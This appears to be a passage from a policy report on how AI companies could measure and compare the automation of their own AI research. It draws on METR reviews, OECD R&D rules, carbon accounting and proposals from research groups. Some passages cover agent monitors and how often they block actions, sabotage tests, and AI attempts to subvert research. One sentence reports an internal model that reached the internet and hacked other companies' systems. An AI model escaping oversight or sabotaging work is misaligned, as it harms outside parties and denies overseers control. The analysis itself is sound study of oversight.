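METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows that rival companies will sometimes let the same outside group examine their models. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. It assessed what the agents could do using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and other evidence. It found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, but that they did much worse when they needed strategic judgement.

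The report covered the risk that agents might start operating without human knowledge or permission. It can show which kinds of work agents can do, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up staff, so it can't be used to calibrate staff's claims. METR says that the project demonstrated how to assess a company periodically, and a later round could include reference tasks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also offers developers a way to analyse how much AI automation speeds up the growth of their models' capabilities.

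METR's later assessment of Anthropic did measure acceleration, but only at one company and only in the progress of its models. It estimated that progress at roughly double the earlier pace (1.9x). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic had published 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. If METR measured another company without access to its unreleased models, the comparison would probably favour Anthropic.

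Outsiders can also disagree with a company about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had far more access for this review than an outside reader has. Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

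In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, as part of its commitment to slowing the pace of development. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's acceleration assessment is separate and began earlier, according to ETV Bharat. Embedded evaluators could check the original logs behind a company's figures, draw the random samples of tasks and staff, and watch how much people correct agents' work, none of which a survey can do.

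Access alone wouldn't make companies' figures comparable, however. Evaluators at one company might time staff while those at another count agents' successes. The evaluators would have to agree on tasks, conditions and publication rules before they started. Moving evaluators between companies could help keep grading consistent, but companies may be reluctant to admit someone who has just seen a rival's research.

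### Saturation, secrecy and cost

Models improve so quickly that tests soon stop distinguishing between them. Anthropic says that models reproduced about 20% of CORE-Bench's results in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks weren't long enough to measure more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) did obtain a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on choices in its analysis.

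Saturation is less of a problem when a test times people than when it scores agents. Even if agents always succeed at a task, the tester can still measure whether a researcher using them takes ten minutes or two hours to get a finished result. But when nearly every task in a set is that easy for agents, the set no longer represents research. The tester would have to add harder tasks every year and keep some old ones so that results can be compared over time. Harder tasks also take longer without AI, and few companies will let staff spend three weeks doing one by hand just to measure the difference.

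Secrecy is a harder problem. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment by arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. Outsiders also can't always test the strongest model without help. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't run their study on Anthropic's best model because Anthropic had limited the public version's abilities in frontier AI research.

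Reference tasks avoid part of this problem because they contain none of the company's research. A company could publish its staff's speedup on them without revealing what it is working on, though it might still consider the speedup sensitive. The tasks have to stay secret until the test, or companies could train on them. Once staff give a task to an internal model, the company has a copy in its logs. The tester could therefore use most tasks in only one round, run that round at all companies in the same week, and then publish the tasks so that others can check the work. The anchors for later rounds would have to come from tasks that staff had done only without AI, or from new tasks similar enough to the old ones to be equally hard.

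The direct cost of a round of testing is small for a large AI company. If a task takes six hours without AI, four with the public model and three with internal tools, running 60 tasks under each condition takes 780 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, the round would cost $117,000, not counting the graders' pay. That is about 0.006% of the annual R&D spending of a company that spends $2 billion a year.

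Outside evaluators' time is scarce. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic alone, so one team assessing four companies in turn at that rate would need 44 weeks. By then the first company would probably have replaced its models, and the results would reflect nearly a year of progress as well as differences between the companies. To avoid this, several teams with the same training would have to assess the companies at the same time, using the same tasks. Comparing classifiers on a shared set of records would take much less effort, and the companies could do it whenever they changed their models.

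## Lessons from R&D statistics and sustainability reporting

A shared test covers a few dozen tasks over a short period, so companies that report regularly also need rules about which work, people and machines to count. Governments have had such rules for R&D since 1963, and companies have had them for carbon emissions since 2001. Both sets of rules apply to organisations as different as banks and aircraft makers.

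### Which work counts as R&D

Official R&D statistics in most rich countries follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, counts an activity as R&D only if it meets five criteria:

- Novel: a company's R&D aims at findings that are new to it and not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: it pursues original ideas that aren't obvious.
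- Uncertain: nobody knows at the outset exactly what it will achieve, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the company plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers, at least inside the company, could use or repeat the results.

Training a model with an untested method would normally meet all five criteria. Copying a method that is already common in the industry would not, so a company catching up with its rivals could spend a lot on improving its models while doing little R&D in this sense.

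The OECD counts software development as R&D only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance, which excludes routine debugging, maintenance and new features built with known methods. Applying this rule would remove much of the code in a company-wide figure like Google's. Suppose AI writes 60% of the 600 lines of ordinary product code that a company merges, and 90% of the 400 lines of research code. AI's share of all the code is 72%, which is 18 percentage points lower than its share of the research code.

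Routine code can still count as R&D when research depends on it. Under the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, a company first asks whether the whole project is R&D, then whether the project needs the software, and finally whether the software serves only that project. If the software has other uses too, only part of its cost counts. A script that records a new experiment's results passes all three steps, although the script itself is routine.

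The OECD also goes through machine-learning projects phase by phase. Preparing data counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Building and training a model usually counts, at best, as "experimental development", the D in R&D. Evaluation can count if the research needs it, depending on the kind of uncertainty it resolves. The OECD presumes that maintaining a model after release does not count. The final version of the OECD's supplement also covers machine-learning projects.

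Britain's tax authority, whose advice the OECD summarises, counts a test as R&D if its results feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that the finished product works. By that rule, a safety test that leads researchers to change the next training run is R&D, while a last check before release may not be. Epoch AI's task list is broader than this rule, since it includes keeping the systems that serve models stable.

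The creativity criterion becomes hard to apply once AI does most of the research. The OECD regards human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to involve a researcher. Read literally, this rule would exclude research at AL5 with nobody involved. The OECD also warns that automation could turn the phases of a machine-learning project into routine work, which would call into question whether they still count as R&D.

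A boundary that moves in this way would distort a figure like Anthropic's 26%. If half the work that Claude leads were reclassified as routine and dropped from the total, the share would fall to 13/87, or 15%, even though Claude still led as much work as before. AI companies would therefore need to define AI R&D by the kind of task, regardless of who or what does it or how routine it has become.

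### An engineer, an agent and a shared cluster

The OECD measures R&D staff in full-time equivalents, meaning the hours a person spends on R&D divided by the hours people conventionally work. It includes people who operate, maintain and repair research equipment as technicians, even if most of their work is routine. A full-time engineer who keeps a company's training cluster running, spending 60% of her time on research runs and 40% on the machines that serve customers, therefore counts as 0.6. Nobody can count as more than 1, however long they work, and people who spend less than a tenth of their time on R&D are normally left out.

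However, the OECD counts support workers as R&D staff only if they support R&D directly. If the engineer works in a central computing department that serves the whole company, the OECD leaves her out of the staff figures and counts a share of her cost as overheads. Suppose a company has 400 full-time researchers and 100 engineers like her, and runs 1,500 agent-workdays a day.

| Who counts | Staff | Agent-workdays per member of staff |
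|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as a headcount | 500 | 3.0 |
| Full-time equivalents, engineers on research teams | 460 | 3.3 |
| Full-time equivalents, engineers in a central department | 400 | 3.8 |

The engineers do the same work in all three rows. Full-time equivalents would be better than a headcount, but AI companies would do better to count engineers by what they work on than by their department. Otherwise a company could raise its figure by moving people to another department.

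R&D statistics count only people as staff, so an AI agent has no full-time equivalent, and there are no conventional working hours to divide its running time by. Under OpenAI's definition, an agent that runs for 24 hours supplies three agent-workdays, whereas a person can never supply more than one full-time equivalent. The agent appears in R&D statistics only as spending, for example on electricity or rented computers. This spending counts even if the agent's work fails, because the statistics include unsuccessful research.

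When that spending is recorded depends on whether a company buys or rents its chips. The OECD counts equipment in full in the year a company buys it and excludes later depreciation, but counts rent every year. A company that buys $300 million of chips and runs agents on them for three years would report $300 million in the first year and nothing in the next two. One that rents equivalent chips for $100 million a year would report $100 million each year. Comparing the two companies' spending on agents would require three-year totals or a yearly charge for owned chips.

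An agent may also run on another company's computers, as when Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's coding agent. The OECD assigns R&D to the organisation that performs it, whoever pays. The cost of tasks that a company buys for its own project is part of its own R&D, but if it orders a separate research project and leaves the details to the supplier, the R&D is the supplier's. A Google researcher who directs Anthropic's agent step by step is therefore doing Google's R&D. If she instead sent a question and got back a finished study, the work would start to look like Anthropic's. The rule prevents two companies from counting the same work, but as agents need less direction, it could move research from the customer's figures to the supplier's.

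Lastly, a company may use the same chips for research and for its products. The OECD recommends splitting the cost and allows several methods, including by the share of users who work on R&D and by the share of time spent on it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that spend 70% of their time on research, and 200 of the 500 people who use them are researchers. Research gets 70,000 chips if they are split by time and 40,000 if they are split by users. If the company runs 2,100 agent-workdays a day, that is 30 per 1,000 research chips by time and 52.5 by users. Companies have precise records of chip use, so they should split the chips by time.

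Time records don't show how much of a training run to count as research when the company will both study and sell the result. For costly prototypes that also do ordinary work, such as the first of a new line of icebreakers, the OECD counts only the extra cost of the experimental part as R&D. That extra cost is hard to identify for a language model, so two companies could reasonably count very different shares of the same kind of run as research.

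### Confidential answers and published totals

National statistical offices collect R&D data by survey, and in many countries the law requires companies to answer. The offices keep each company's answers secret and publish totals, so the OECD can report that American businesses spent $634 billion on R&D in 2021, nearly 43% of it on software, without revealing what any one company spent.

Companies have less reason to exaggerate when their answers are confidential. A company that publishes a high acceleration figure may gain customers, investors or recruits, but it gains none of these from a figure that only a statistician will see. It could also give the statistician details that it would never show a rival, such as how it divides its compute.

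Publishing only a total keeps each company's figure confidential only if enough companies contribute to it. Suppose the published total for three AI companies is 10,000 agent-workdays a day. If the first company ran 4,000 and the second has published its own figure of 3,500, the first can work out that the third ran 2,500. Statistical offices withhold totals like this one. Because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, an office might be able to publish little more than one combined figure. That would be enough to show whether agents are doing more of the industry's research than a year ago, but not to rank companies.

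Confidential surveys don't guarantee careful answers either. The OECD notes that people who fill in R&D surveys often have little incentive to read the instructions, so more notes and examples aren't enough. It considers regular informal contact between statisticians and companies critical, because they can discuss real cases and resolve ambiguities. It also admits that confidentiality makes it hard to judge how widespread misreporting is, since nobody can assess the answers collectively.

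In 2016 Amazon declined to report R&D separately to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It argued that its staff work on new and existing products at the same time, so any dividing line would be "imprecise". An AI company could argue the same about an engineer who makes a model run faster for both customers and research agents. But a rough split of her time, as other companies do for their staff, would be more useful than none.

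Experience with software suggests that even a mature standard needs constant upkeep. The OECD says software is one of the main reasons, if not the main reason, people ask it to clarify the manual. As companies write more software, small differences in judging which of it is R&D can have very large effects on the totals.

### Boundaries and base years in carbon accounts

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is the standard that most companies use to count their emissions. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a group of large companies, published the protocol's corporate standard in 2001 and revised it in 2004. A company first chooses its organisational boundary. Under the equity-share approach, it counts emissions in proportion to how much of each operation it owns. Under the control approach, it counts all emissions from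 operations it controls and none from the rest. If a company owns half of a data centre that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, it reports 50,000 tonnes under the first approach. Under the second, it reports 100,000 tonnes if it controls the data centre and none if it doesn't.

Because the standard allows both approaches, two companies that follow it correctly can still report different emissions for identical operations. They have to say which approach they used, so readers can at least tell when the approaches differ. An AI company that owns part of a research laboratory would face the same choice over whether to count the laboratory's researchers and agents.

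The standard also sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. A power station's Scope 1 emissions reappear in the Scope 2 of the companies that buy its electricity. This double counting is deliberate, because both the power station and its customers can help reduce the emissions, but it means nobody should add up the scopes of different companies.

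AI companies could separate their figures in a similar way:

1. The first scope would cover agents that run on the company's own models.
2. The second would cover other developers' models that its staff use.
3. The third would cover AI that its suppliers use, for example to produce training data.

A reader could then see how much of a company's code share came from a rival's AI, which none of the present figures reveal.

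The most useful rule in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol may be base-year recalculation. A company picks a base year to measure its progress against. It recalculates that year's emissions if there is a significant effect from buying or selling a business, changing its method or finding an error, but not if it simply grows or shrinks.

Suppose an AI company merged 1,000 lines of code a day in 2025, of which AI wrote 400. In 2026 it buys a start-up that had merged 500 lines a day in 2025, of which AI wrote 450. The combined company then reports that AI wrote 60% of its merged code in 2026. AI had already written 57% of the two businesses' combined code in 2025 (850 of 1,500 lines a day), so its share rose by about 3 percentage points, rather than the 20 points implied by a comparison with the first company's original 40%.

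The same rule would apply when a company changes its method or its judge. OpenAI, for example, would have had to recalculate September's figures using November's method. Each company could start restating its figures immediately, without agreement from the others. This would make each company's trends more reliable, but levels would still not be comparable between companies.

### Comparable without being uniform

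The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules that most countries use, distinguishes comparability from uniformity. Under its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, comparable information makes like things look alike and different things look different, so forcing unlike things into the same form makes information less comparable.

A common figure for the share of code written by AI could fail in this way if only some companies merge their experimental code. Reporting product code and experimental code separately would be less uniform, because companies that don't merge theirs would have a gap in their tables. But the gap would show readers what those companies' figures leave out.

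Accountants have found several compromises between making every company follow one rule and letting each choose its own. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit, wrote separate standards for 77 industries, reasoning that an airline and a bank affect the environment and society in different ways. Each standard also lists activity metrics, which measure the size of a company's operations and give readers a denominator that an outside body chose in advance. Airlines, for instance, report the number of seats they fly multiplied by the distance flown, and readers can divide fuel use by that figure.

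The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over SASB's standards in 2022 and issued its own first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability in general, and companies that follow it must consider SASB's metrics for their industry. IFRS S2 covers climate and requires companies to report emissions in all three scopes, generally measured using the 2004 edition of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. National governments decide whether companies must comply.

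SASB's industry categories are far too broad for AI R&D, since AI developers would share a software category with companies that sell payroll programs. SASB's approach could work if metrics were set for each kind of research work instead of each industry. For example, every company would report how quickly people and agents finish training runs, but only companies that build robots would report on experiments with robots.

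Segment reporting takes the opposite approach. Large listed companies must break down their results by segment, meaning the parts of the business that top managers review separately. US rules since 1997, and international rules issued in 2006, require companies to show these segments "through the eyes of management", using the same divisions and measures as their internal reports. Two competitors may therefore define their segments, and even their profits, differently.

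When companies report on their segments using the measures they manage by, readers lose comparability between companies but learn how each one is run. Companies can produce this information with little effort, and one that invented flattering measures for outsiders would have to manage itself by them. A company that reorganises must also recast its results for earlier periods. In 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved DeepMind's costs from its "Other Bets" segment to its corporate costs and recast past results to match. If it hadn't recast them, Other Bets would have seemed to cut its losses.

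For AI companies, this approach would mean publishing whichever acceleration figures managers use to assign chips or decide how many people to hire. If Anthropic's managers use success rates and OpenAI's use agent spending, each company would publish that figure. This would help outsiders follow each company, but it would formalise the current practice of every company reporting a different quantity.

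Segment reporting has a second feature that would suit any of these approaches. The segments have to be reconciled with the company's audited accounts, so that anything left out shows up as a difference. An AI company could do the same for its R&D spending:

| Step | Invented figures |
|---|---|
| R&D expense in the audited accounts | $3.0 billion |
| Subtract depreciation of research chips | −$0.5 billion |
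| Add research chips bought this year | +$0.9 billion |
| Subtract research that others performed under contract | −$0.2 billion |
| R&D performed in the company, as the OECD defines it | $3.2 billion |

Readers would notice if a rival's table started from a figure that left out stock-based pay. The OECD counts stock options as labour costs, so a company that followed its rules would have to include them. Audited accounts don't contain agent-workdays or automation levels, so readers can use reconciliation to check a denominator, such as spending, but an outside evaluator would still have to check the numerator.

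### Whether standards have made reports comparable

Investors often judge companies by ESG ratings, which score their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six leading agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At a correlation of 0.54, one agency's ratings explain only about 29% of the variation in another's.

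To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement among three sources:

| Source | What it means for ESG ratings | Share of the disagreement | A counterpart in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category differently | 56% | One judge rates a task AL3 and another rates it AL4 |
| Scope | Agencies include different categories | 38% | One company counts planning and another counts only code |
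| Weight | Agencies give the categories different importance | 6% | One company weights tasks by tokens and another by hours |

The small share for weights is surprising, because arguments over how to combine scores are often about weights. If AI R&D were similar, agreeing on a standard mix of tasks would achieve little until companies also measured each task the same way. But weights may matter more for AI R&D, where AI does nearly all of some tasks and hardly any of others. In the earlier two-task example, changing only the weights moved the share at AL4 from 10% to 90%. The study also compared several agencies' ratings of the same companies, whereas each AI company rates only itself, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their figures comes from the companies and how much from the way they rate themselves.

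Berg and colleagues also detected a rater effect, meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored the company in particular categories. Evaluators of AI companies could make the same mistake if they expect a company with famous models to have highly automated research. They could guard against it by rating task records with the company's name removed, as far as the records allow.

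Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against a standard ESG rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure, companies could manipulate it, and nobody would have a reason to develop a better one. They also find that the existing ratings, despite disagreeing, contain some useful information, especially about stock returns. In a short article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) supports standardising what companies disclose, but warns that regulating how others interpret it could hinder innovation. He expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay.

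The same division would suit AI R&D. Companies could publish standard data, such as success rates by task, time shares and the number of human corrections, and leave outsiders to combine them. If METR and Epoch AI calculated different speedups from the same data, readers could trace the difference to the assumptions each group made. At present, readers can't tell whether two companies' figures differ because of the research, the data or the assumptions.

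Voluntary reports under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol have left large gaps, even though emissions have a physical unit and so should be easier to compare than ESG ratings. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaassen and Stoll, 2021) estimates that the reports of the technology companies it studied omitted half of their total emissions. The gaps arose because companies reported inconsistently to different audiences, drew incomplete boundaries or left out whole activities, particularly in Scope 3. Most of these problems concern what a company includes, so they can occur even if all its measurements are correct.

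Making reports compulsory doesn't necessarily make their figures comparable. Britain has required listed companies to report their emissions since 2013, but the original rule let them choose their own method if they explained it. They also had to divide their emissions by a measure of activity that they chose. One company could use revenue and its competitor staff numbers, much as AI companies now choose between researchers and calendar days.

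The British rule seems to have changed what companies did. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. This is evidence that reporting can change what companies do even when the figures are hard to compare, though it doesn't show whether the figures became more comparable. The equivalent effect for AI companies is also unclear. Under pressure to improve their acceleration figures, they might automate more research or just count it more generously.

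### Why research is harder to count than carbon

Companies emit several greenhouse gases and report them all in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scientists outside the companies estimate this conversion factor, and it is the same for a farm and a gas field.

AI R&D has no such conversion factor. We would need to know how much a finished training run and a well-chosen research question each contribute to progress before we could add them together. The hours the work would have taken without AI are the nearest thing to a common unit, but they have to be estimated and don't measure quality. Agent-workdays are worse, because a better model does more in the same eight hours.

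Rapid change also makes a base year less useful for comparison. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that builds a new factory does not recalculate its base-year emissions, and adds the factory's emissions to later totals. A new kind of research task is harder to handle because nobody did it in the base year. Companies would have to report such tasks separately, and base-year tasks would make up a shrinking share of their work.

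A body like the OECD would find it difficult to revise the categories often enough to keep up. It published one edition of the *Frascati Manual* in 2002 and the next full revision in 2015, and was still consulting on how to treat machine learning ten years later. Work at AI companies changes much faster. A standard for AI R&D would need a small core that stays fixed for years, such as the boundary rules and the duty to restate, and a task list that a technical group could update every few months.

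Finally, there are very few AI companies. National R&D surveys cover thousands of businesses, so no single business can have much effect on the totals or the rules. With five AI companies, one that redefined "agent" could shift the industry total, and each would know which proposed rule favoured it. But statisticians could also visit every company, watch how each one applies the rules to the same borderline cases, and publish the answers they agree on, an advantage that neither the OECD nor the ISSB has.

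## Proposals and laws for common reporting

Research groups and AI companies have made several proposals for what companies should report about AI's role in their own research, and a few laws already cover related risks. The proposals are largely consistent on which subjects to report but give much less guidance on how to measure them.

### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They group fourteen metrics by whether the data comes from experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, monitoring of day-to-day research or records of how the company is organised. They also rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

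| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Benchmarks of AI R&D skills | High | Low |
| | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests of whether safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
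| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Monitoring | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
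| | How compute is split between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| | Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| | Actions AI may take with and without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only benchmarks and staff surveys are both highly feasible and low in sensitivity, and companies already publish both. But benchmark results depend on the setup, and Chan and colleagues say surveys of productivity gains are especially hard to compare between companies. So the figures that are easiest to publish are a poor basis for ranking companies. Capital share would be a better start. It is just as feasible, only moderately sensitive and comes with a formula, though chip prices and how stock is treated affect it.

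Chan and colleagues advise companies to track the extent of automation through headcount, the split of compute and capital share. They recommend starting with benchmarks and surveys to see whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other research. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, write the surveys and build the time-tracking software. Chan and colleagues call the survey on high-stakes decisions one of the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight, but they rate its feasibility as only low to moderate, because a company must first settle which decisions count as high-stakes.

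They recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. The metrics they suggest for this are high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the split of compute, and capital share, which include both of the metrics they rate as highly sensitive. Totals would reveal less to rivals, but they mostly reflect the largest company. If company A spends $10 billion on R&D, 80% of it on compute, and company B spends $1 billion, 40% of it on compute, their combined capital share is 76%. Doubling B's share would raise the combined figure only to 80%.

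Even comparable metrics could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all of the research while one human task, such as setting the research direction, still limited the overall pace. Suppose AI speeds up each task it automates tenfold. By Amdahl's law, raising the automated share of the original work from 80% to 90% increases the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5.3, but raising it from 90% to 100% nearly doubles the speedup to 10.

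The audience also affects how honestly a company is likely to report a figure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, whereas a company that wants investors has a reason to overstate it. Giving the public and the government the same headline figure, with more detail for the government, would make it harder for a company to understate automation to the government while overstating it to investors.

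### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In its September post, Anthropic proposes measuring agent oversight and compute allocation alongside the R&D Automation Index. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish all three measures regularly, and gives values for oversight and compute.

In August, a monitor checked every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before they carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which comes to at least 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated checks and passed about 50 of them to people.

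A low blocking rate could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses many dangerous actions. Suppose company A blocks one action in 50,000 and company B blocks one in 20,000, with no false alarms. If A's monitor catches only 20% of dangerous actions and B's catches 80%, then one in every 10,000 actions by A's agents is dangerous, compared with one in every 16,000 by B's. A's agents would then attempt dangerous actions more often, even though A's blocking rate is lower. Companies would therefore need to publish the blocking rate together with the results of sabotage tests like the ones Chan and colleagues propose.

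In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D. One week is a short sample. If a large training run raised total R&D compute by half while safety compute stayed the same, the 6% would become 4%. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers its estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips.

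OpenAI's 77% is the growth in workweeks spent on safety and alignment, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of chips, so the two figures don't show which company puts more of its resources into safety. A common report would need to give the share of staff time and the share of compute that each company spends on safety.

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track indicators of recursive self-improvement and report them publicly. It argued in its September report that people need information about how the most capable systems drive research, as well as about specific risks, incidents and safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, posted on 21 September, calls for common measurements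 and incident-reporting protocols within a system of national and international standards.

A law requiring companies to report "indicators" wouldn't produce a common figure unless it also defined those indicators. OpenAI could comply by reporting success rates and Anthropic by reporting automation levels, just as British companies could choose their own method under the original emissions rule.

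Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concerns risk more than measurement. It names automated R&D as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, and would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI R&D. The spending threshold would need a definition of R&D like the OECD's. For example, a company below the revenue threshold that spent $0.9 billion in cash and $0.2 billion in stock on AI R&D would be covered only if the definition included stock.

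### Public or confidential, voluntary or compulsory

Two American research organisations have published their own lists of what to report. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) present the findings of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. They sort indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI R&D skills and signs from inside companies. They consider three indicators both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the measured pace of AI R&D, and researchers' own impressions. They don't mark the division of R&D spending as either, although Chan and colleagues consider capital share highly feasible to collect.

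Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) build partly on CSET's list in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They want each company to report, among other things, how often people review or correct AI's work on each type of task, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones.

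| Proposal | Who would see the figures | Would the law require them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The public for some; governments for sensitive ones, perhaps as industry totals | They ask governments to develop a reporting system |
| Toner and colleagues | Possibly two tiers, with details for the government and a general report for the public | Workshop participants disagreed |
| Fist and colleagues | Generally the public | Not for metrics; yes for risk management and incidents |
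| Anthropic's three measures | The public | Anthropic publishes them voluntarily |
| OpenAI | The public | Yes |

The research groups' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the groups overlap. Khan helped write both the CSET and the Institute for Progress reports, and Toner took part in a workshop that informed Chan and colleagues' list.

Chan and colleagues disagree with Fist and colleagues most about commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues rate the split of a company's compute as highly sensitive, while Fist and colleagues want companies to publish it. Fist and colleagues argue that leading developers in the US and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns. The first argument is convincing for general facts, such as how performance grows with compute, but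 it doesn't apply to a company's own compute budget. The case for publishing that budget therefore depends only on the public interest.

People also disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could give companies' lawyers more say over what the companies share and could lock in outdated indicators. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. But informal sharing doesn't give outsiders a regular series of figures, and a company that reports voluntarily can stop when a figure becomes embarrassing. A law would avoid locking in outdated indicators if it set only the duty to report and the reporting dates, and left the definitions to a technical group.

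Several of the proposals include outside checks. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data using standard protocols. Anthropic plans for the embedded evaluators who monitor its metrics to have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Fist and colleagues would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI, send staff into the companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. Standard protocols would help most in making companies' figures comparable, since access alone doesn't put them on the same scale.

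Even the detailed proposals let companies make most of the decisions about how to count. Chan and colleagues give a formula for capital share, say whom to exclude from headcount, and ask for both the mean and the median of researchers' time shares. But they only suggest categories of work, and they warn that comparisons between companies could be misleading without standard protocols.

### What the law requires

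Published analyses point to no binding rule that asks an AI company for an acceleration figure in a common form.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to the subject. Large developers must describe how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their most capable models, as Chan and colleagues quote it. Companies could comply with good descriptions that give no figure for how much AI speeds up their research. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. Fist and colleagues find that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

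SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Fist and colleagues think this protection could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research is creating a catastrophic danger, so the public might learn of an extreme case even without regular reports.

Fist and colleagues say that all US federal and state law in August 2026 requires only minimal public disclosure of metrics on AI capabilities and R&D automation. They give California and New York as examples of states with laws on risk management. They don't discuss Illinois's SB 315 alongside those two, so their general statement is weaker evidence about Illinois.

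In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Toner and colleagues say that the code, like SB 53, does little to reveal indicators of AI R&D automation. They add that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which could exclude much of the research at American companies. The Act requires some disclosure of training compute, according to Chan and colleagues, but compute is only one input to a model.

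In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to gather information privately from leading developers. That September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required regular reporting, but it never finalised the rule.

Fist and colleagues describe two relevant bills before Congress in August 2026:

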